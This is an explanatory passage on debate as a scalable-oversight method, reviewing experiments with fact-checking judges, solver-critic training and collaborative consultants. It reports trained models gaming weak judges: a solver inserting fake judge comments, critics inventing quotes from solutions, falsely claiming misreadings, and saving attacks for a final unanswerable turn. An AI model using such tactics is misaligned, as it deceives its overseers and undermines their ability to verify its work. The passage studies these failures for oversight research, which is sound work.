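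Kenton and colleagues also ran a small test of splitting up complex arguments. They asked the solver to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a length limit, for a judge working without a critic. The solver reached a lower peak accuracy than in ordinary training and then deteriorated quickly. The researchers think the format may have distracted the model from the mathematics. The judge still saw all the steps together and ruled on the final answer, so the test differs from having separate judges check each step.

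Ruling on the final answer also weakens one of debate's main advantages. Under the one-flaw rule, a critic wins by showing that one step is wrong. In this experiment, a solution with a faulty step could still end in the right number, so a judge who accepted the criticism might have to solve the problem anyway.

### When a few fact-checks make a judge worse

Looking up debaters' claims a few times led judges to more wrong verdicts in an informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026.

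The debates were about three invented continents, each described in a document about a page long. The debaters were two copies of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and both could read the document. One defended the right answer to a question, the other defended a wrong one, and each made three statements. The judge read the debate but not the document. It could ask another copy of the same model whether the document supported a statement, and that fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

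The table shows how often the judge chose the wrong answer.

| Fact-checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Both judges' error rates were 7.5 percentage points higher with two fact-checks than with none. The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without fact-checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

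About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors began with a misleading answer from the fact-checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether the document said an organization had paid a penalty "without dispute". The document said the organization had paid and did not mention a dispute. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

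About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors came from its own reasoning. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest debater's answer was right. Ought's judges made a similar mistake when they accepted a conclusion because the claims given in support of it were all true.

The rebuttal budget was the same in every condition, so it can't explain the increase. A single fact-check covers one statement out of many, and the judge gave the result too much weight. More fact-checks might correct this by testing the other side's statements too, but the evidence is limited. The test with 20 fact-checks covered only 39 debates, and a judge whose true error rate was still 5.3% would make no errors in that many debates about 12% of the time.

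Each of the other figures is based on 318 debates. The 70B judge's errors rose from 6 to 30, which is less likely to be chance. The 8B judge's increase from 59 errors to 68 with one fact-check could easily be noise. Each of the 106 questions was debated three times, so the results are less independent than the totals suggest.

The experimenter also suggested that a better fact-checker might prevent some of the errors. The results include no score for judges who saw only the two competing answers, so it is unclear how much the debates helped. A language model wrote both answers to every question, and the wrong ones may have sounded less plausible.

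### What trained debaters exploit

When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, it learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or to a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained using the correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the solver without a critic and the model trained using the correct answers.

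Training with a critic raised the solver's peak accuracy by only two points, but accuracy then held steady, whereas it fell after the peak without a critic. A developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than the higher peak.

The critic learned some useful habits, such as pointing out steps the solver had skipped. It also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, for example whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Against the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed by making up quotes from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. A rule like Ought's, which prevented misquotation, would block the invented quotes but not the other bluffs.

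Kenton and colleagues partly defend this in their post. They plan to keep only the solver's first answer after training, so the critic's honesty matters less to them than whether its attacks push the solver towards correct solutions.

Some models were then told to mislead the judge from the start. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problems correctly earned more reward. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept bluffing throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's accuracy still rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. Training could easily override these instructions, so the test is weaker evidence about a model that had learned to deceive.

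Another team had more trouble with its critic models. In a July 2026 progress report, it described training Qwen3-30B on harder problems from a mathematics dataset, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the shorter debates, the critic spoke once, after the solver. In the longer ones, the solver then replied and the critic spoke again. Each turn was limited to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

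The solver became more accurate in both versions, and with the smaller judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. In the longer version, however, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solver at first and attacked only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

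These errors are false negatives, in which the judge rejects correct solutions, whereas judges in Ought's experiment accepted false claims. They also explain how a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average, so the solver has an incentive to produce them even though the judge rejects most of them.

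The team blamed the critic's last word and the lack of any reward for honest criticism. That explanation fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that their weakened judge did better when the solver had the last word, although the two experiments also used different models and problems. The team suggested having both sides give their final statements at the same time, or penalizing a critic when the solver can show that its criticism is baseless. It did not yet know whether these changes would work or whether the critic would find new ways to trick the judge.

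The main results are preliminary because they come from a single training run for each version. Kenton and colleagues also think the model could already solve most of these problems before training, and that limiting its reasoning made it artificially weak. Even so, critics in both experiments learned to exploit the judge, and larger budgets gave them more ways to do it.

### A first attempt to train prover-estimator debate

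The protocol designed to prevent obfuscation has been tested in practice only on a very small scale. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play the prover and the estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. Larger models, instead of a human, judged the final subclaims.

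The models barely learned during training. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims were barely relevant to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not carry over to models trained this way, and say that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. That is hard to accept because the limitations they list include small models, limited computing power and shallow debates. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' rulings instead of using the protocol's zero-sum reward. They did not measure obfuscation or build arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment does not show whether the protocol prevents false positives.

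### Letting the debaters change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak judge should not have to settle a dispute between stronger models. In their method, two AI consultants begin with different answers. After each exchange, both identify the point on which their disagreement depends, reconsider their confidence, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The judge gives a verdict once they agree or run out of turns.

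The researchers compared these collaborative discussions with debates in which neither side could change its answer. They used difficult questions that mostly require expert knowledge, and focused on those where one consultant started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after the discussions and 49.2% after the debates. Guessing between the two answers would be right 50% of the time, so the debates seem to have left the judges no better off than guessing.

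The improvement does not have to come from better judging. When the consultants agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer. Suppose they agree on the right answer in 45% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 20%, and still disagree in 35%. A judge who guesses in the remaining disputes would be right in

0.45 + 0.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.63

of all cases. In this invented example, the judge is no more capable than before and accepts every wrong answer that the consultants agree on. The method avoids the judge's difficulty with complex arguments by letting the consultants settle most of them.

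The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that the method beats debate when the judge is weak and the consultants are well calibrated. But their measure of calibration compares a consultant's confidence with the answer it chooses, not with the truth, so a consultant that is certain of a wrong answer and keeps choosing it would get a perfect score.

The comparison also assumes that both consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues say that debate and their method are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But their method gives such a model an additional way to win, because it can refuse to change its mind and may sometimes persuade the honest consultant to adopt a false answer. In a debate, the honest side would still be arguing for the truth when the judge decided.
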